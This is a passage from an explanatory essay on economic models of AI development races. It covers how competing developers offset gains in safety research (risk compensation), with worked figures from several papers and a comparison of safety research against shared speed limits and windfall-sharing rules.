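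The paper identifies a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. As a simple illustration, suppose success is worth 1 to the winner and every firm loses 4 if doom occurs. If the chance of doom is 30%, winning has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But a firm that drops out still loses 4 if a rival causes doom, and it gives up its chance of success. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate" for this reason.

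Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. It also raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives if the market is above the critical size, but lowers that risk if the market is below it, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly argues that better capabilities can increase what a reasonable developer is willing to spend on safety.

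A cheaper safety measure frees staff and computing power, so it works partly like extra resources. If the result carries over, the same measure could do more good among three developers than among ten. This supports combining safety research with limits on the number of developers, though having fewer developers would also raise prices and give each one more power.

### Races that unfold over time

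Several of these models treat the race as a single decision that ends in either success or catastrophe. Real developers watch one another, change course, and learn from smaller accidents. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents that did limited damage, and a model with only two outcomes cannot represent such incidents. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may rush to deploy AI to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long because each wants to learn from its rivals' experience.

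*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing what people know how to handle, rises at speed g. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, disaster strikes at a rate called the hazard and ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

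Each firm's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do next. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for both firms to develop only as fast as safety work allows. Between the two values, both outcomes are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, the firms race if safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At g = 0.75 the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes possible. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, which rules out permanent racing. Faster safety progress therefore encourages restraint, because a firm gains less by getting ahead of a threshold that is moving quickly.

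A lower hazard has the opposite effect. At g = 0.75, cutting the hazard from 0.4 to 0.2 makes racing the only equilibrium of the two. Safety research therefore encourages pacing if it raises the level of capability people can handle safely, but encourages firms to exceed that level if it only makes doing so less dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is nearly the opposite of the result on information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams cannot respond to each other over time. AI companies can respond to each other, so the newer result seems more relevant to them. But Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, leaves out learning from accidents, because safety advances at a fixed speed and the first disaster ends the game.

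### An estimate of how much safety survives

Gan (2026) quantified the compensation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's scenario, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

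Slowing down allows safety knowledge to build up, but a developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is 8.25%. If all three had to slow down together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because nobody would lose ground to a rival.

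If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers raise their research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, the developers' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. When productivity doubles, they reach the maximum research share of 95% and cancel 29% of the reduction, compared with 34% when productivity rises by half. This fits the idea that compensation weakens once developers hit a limit.

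By this estimate, most of the benefit of safety research remains when developers compete. The figures are illustrative, since the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that each developer's research share stays constant. The estimated proportion given back is still a more plausible guess than full compensation, which requires a particular relationship between the numbers.

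### Signs of risk compensation among developers

The best evidence for risk compensation comes from outside AI. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study in which Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and says the evidence is especially strong for NASCAR, an American motor-racing series. Racing drivers resemble AI developers more closely than ordinary motorists do because they compete for a prize, but they bear much more of the danger themselves than developers do.

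The post suggests RLHF as a possible example in AI, since by making models more reliable it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. There are better examples from 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only after strengthening its safeguards, and if Pachocki is right that trust in monitoring will increasingly limit progress, better monitoring would bring more capable models sooner.

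In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra's safeguards let through about a fifth as many harmful hacking requests as GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If each request that got through could do about five times as much harm with Astra, the more capable model, that would cancel out the improvement. Nobody has published an estimate of how much more harm each request could do, and OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

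Companies' safety policies partly offset improvements in safeguards by allowing more dangerous models once their safeguards are good enough. This can be a sensible way to get the benefits of AI, but it means better safeguards will not necessarily bring the risk below the level the policy accepts.

None of these cases shows what the companies would have done without the better safeguards. They might have released the same models anyway, in which case no added risk-taking offset the safeguards' benefit. Experiments can vary the danger directly, but their conditions are very different from those real companies face. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5 over about nine rounds, at three levels of risk. A setback wipes out only a winner's own earnings, so the game leaves out the harm to other people that makes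 the real race dangerous.

### Cheaper safety compared with common rules

In these models, safety research reduces risk more consistently than the phrase "risk compensation" suggests. It always helps in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, keeps roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its benefit in Gan's estimates, and keeps all of its benefit once developers reach the limit of performance. Risk compensation is most dangerous when the safety improvement is modest and developers are holding back out of fear.

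Requiring every competitor to bear the alignment tax keeps careful developers from losing customers to rivals, but it does not stop any of them from using the added safety to pursue more performance. When Gan required all three developers to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they cut back on serving customers and raised their research share to 75%. The risk fell from 75% to 54%. Setting a common limit on research shares instead, with safety still at 5%, cut the risk to 6%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

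The limit must also apply to every developer. If one developer slowed to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by single firms, since in their model a credible promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too. Rivals slow down in both models, and the results differ mainly in emphasis, because a partial response still leaves most of the danger in place.

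Rules can also change the prize for winning or the penalty for disaster, rather than the speed of development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to study an agreement under which the winner would share extreme profits. If sharing halved the enmity in the example with two fully informed teams and a tax of 1, the risk would fall from 67% to 42%, the same drop as if research halved the tax. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that the race will stop only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and calculates how much private liability that would take, though a bankrupt company could not pay it.

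Shared limits on speed substantially delay the benefits of AI. In Gan's model, the coordinated race takes 69 months instead of 18, and the calculation leaves out what the public loses by waiting more than four years longer for better medicines and other benefits. It also leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, and counting those would favor going even more slowly. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the shared limit lowers it to about 4%, so the delay reduces the risk by much less.

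Research and rules can strengthen each other, but research also makes some rules harder to keep. In the two-developer example, an 80% safety breakthrough alone leaves the risk at 10% and each developer with $45 billion. If a rule also limited both to the standard model, the risk would be 2% and each would have $49 billion, so both would gain by accepting it. Before the breakthrough, neither developer wanted to release the advanced model, so no rule was necessary. Afterward, a developer that broke the rule alone would gain another $7.4 billion, so the rule would need inspections and penalties that make cheating cost more than that.
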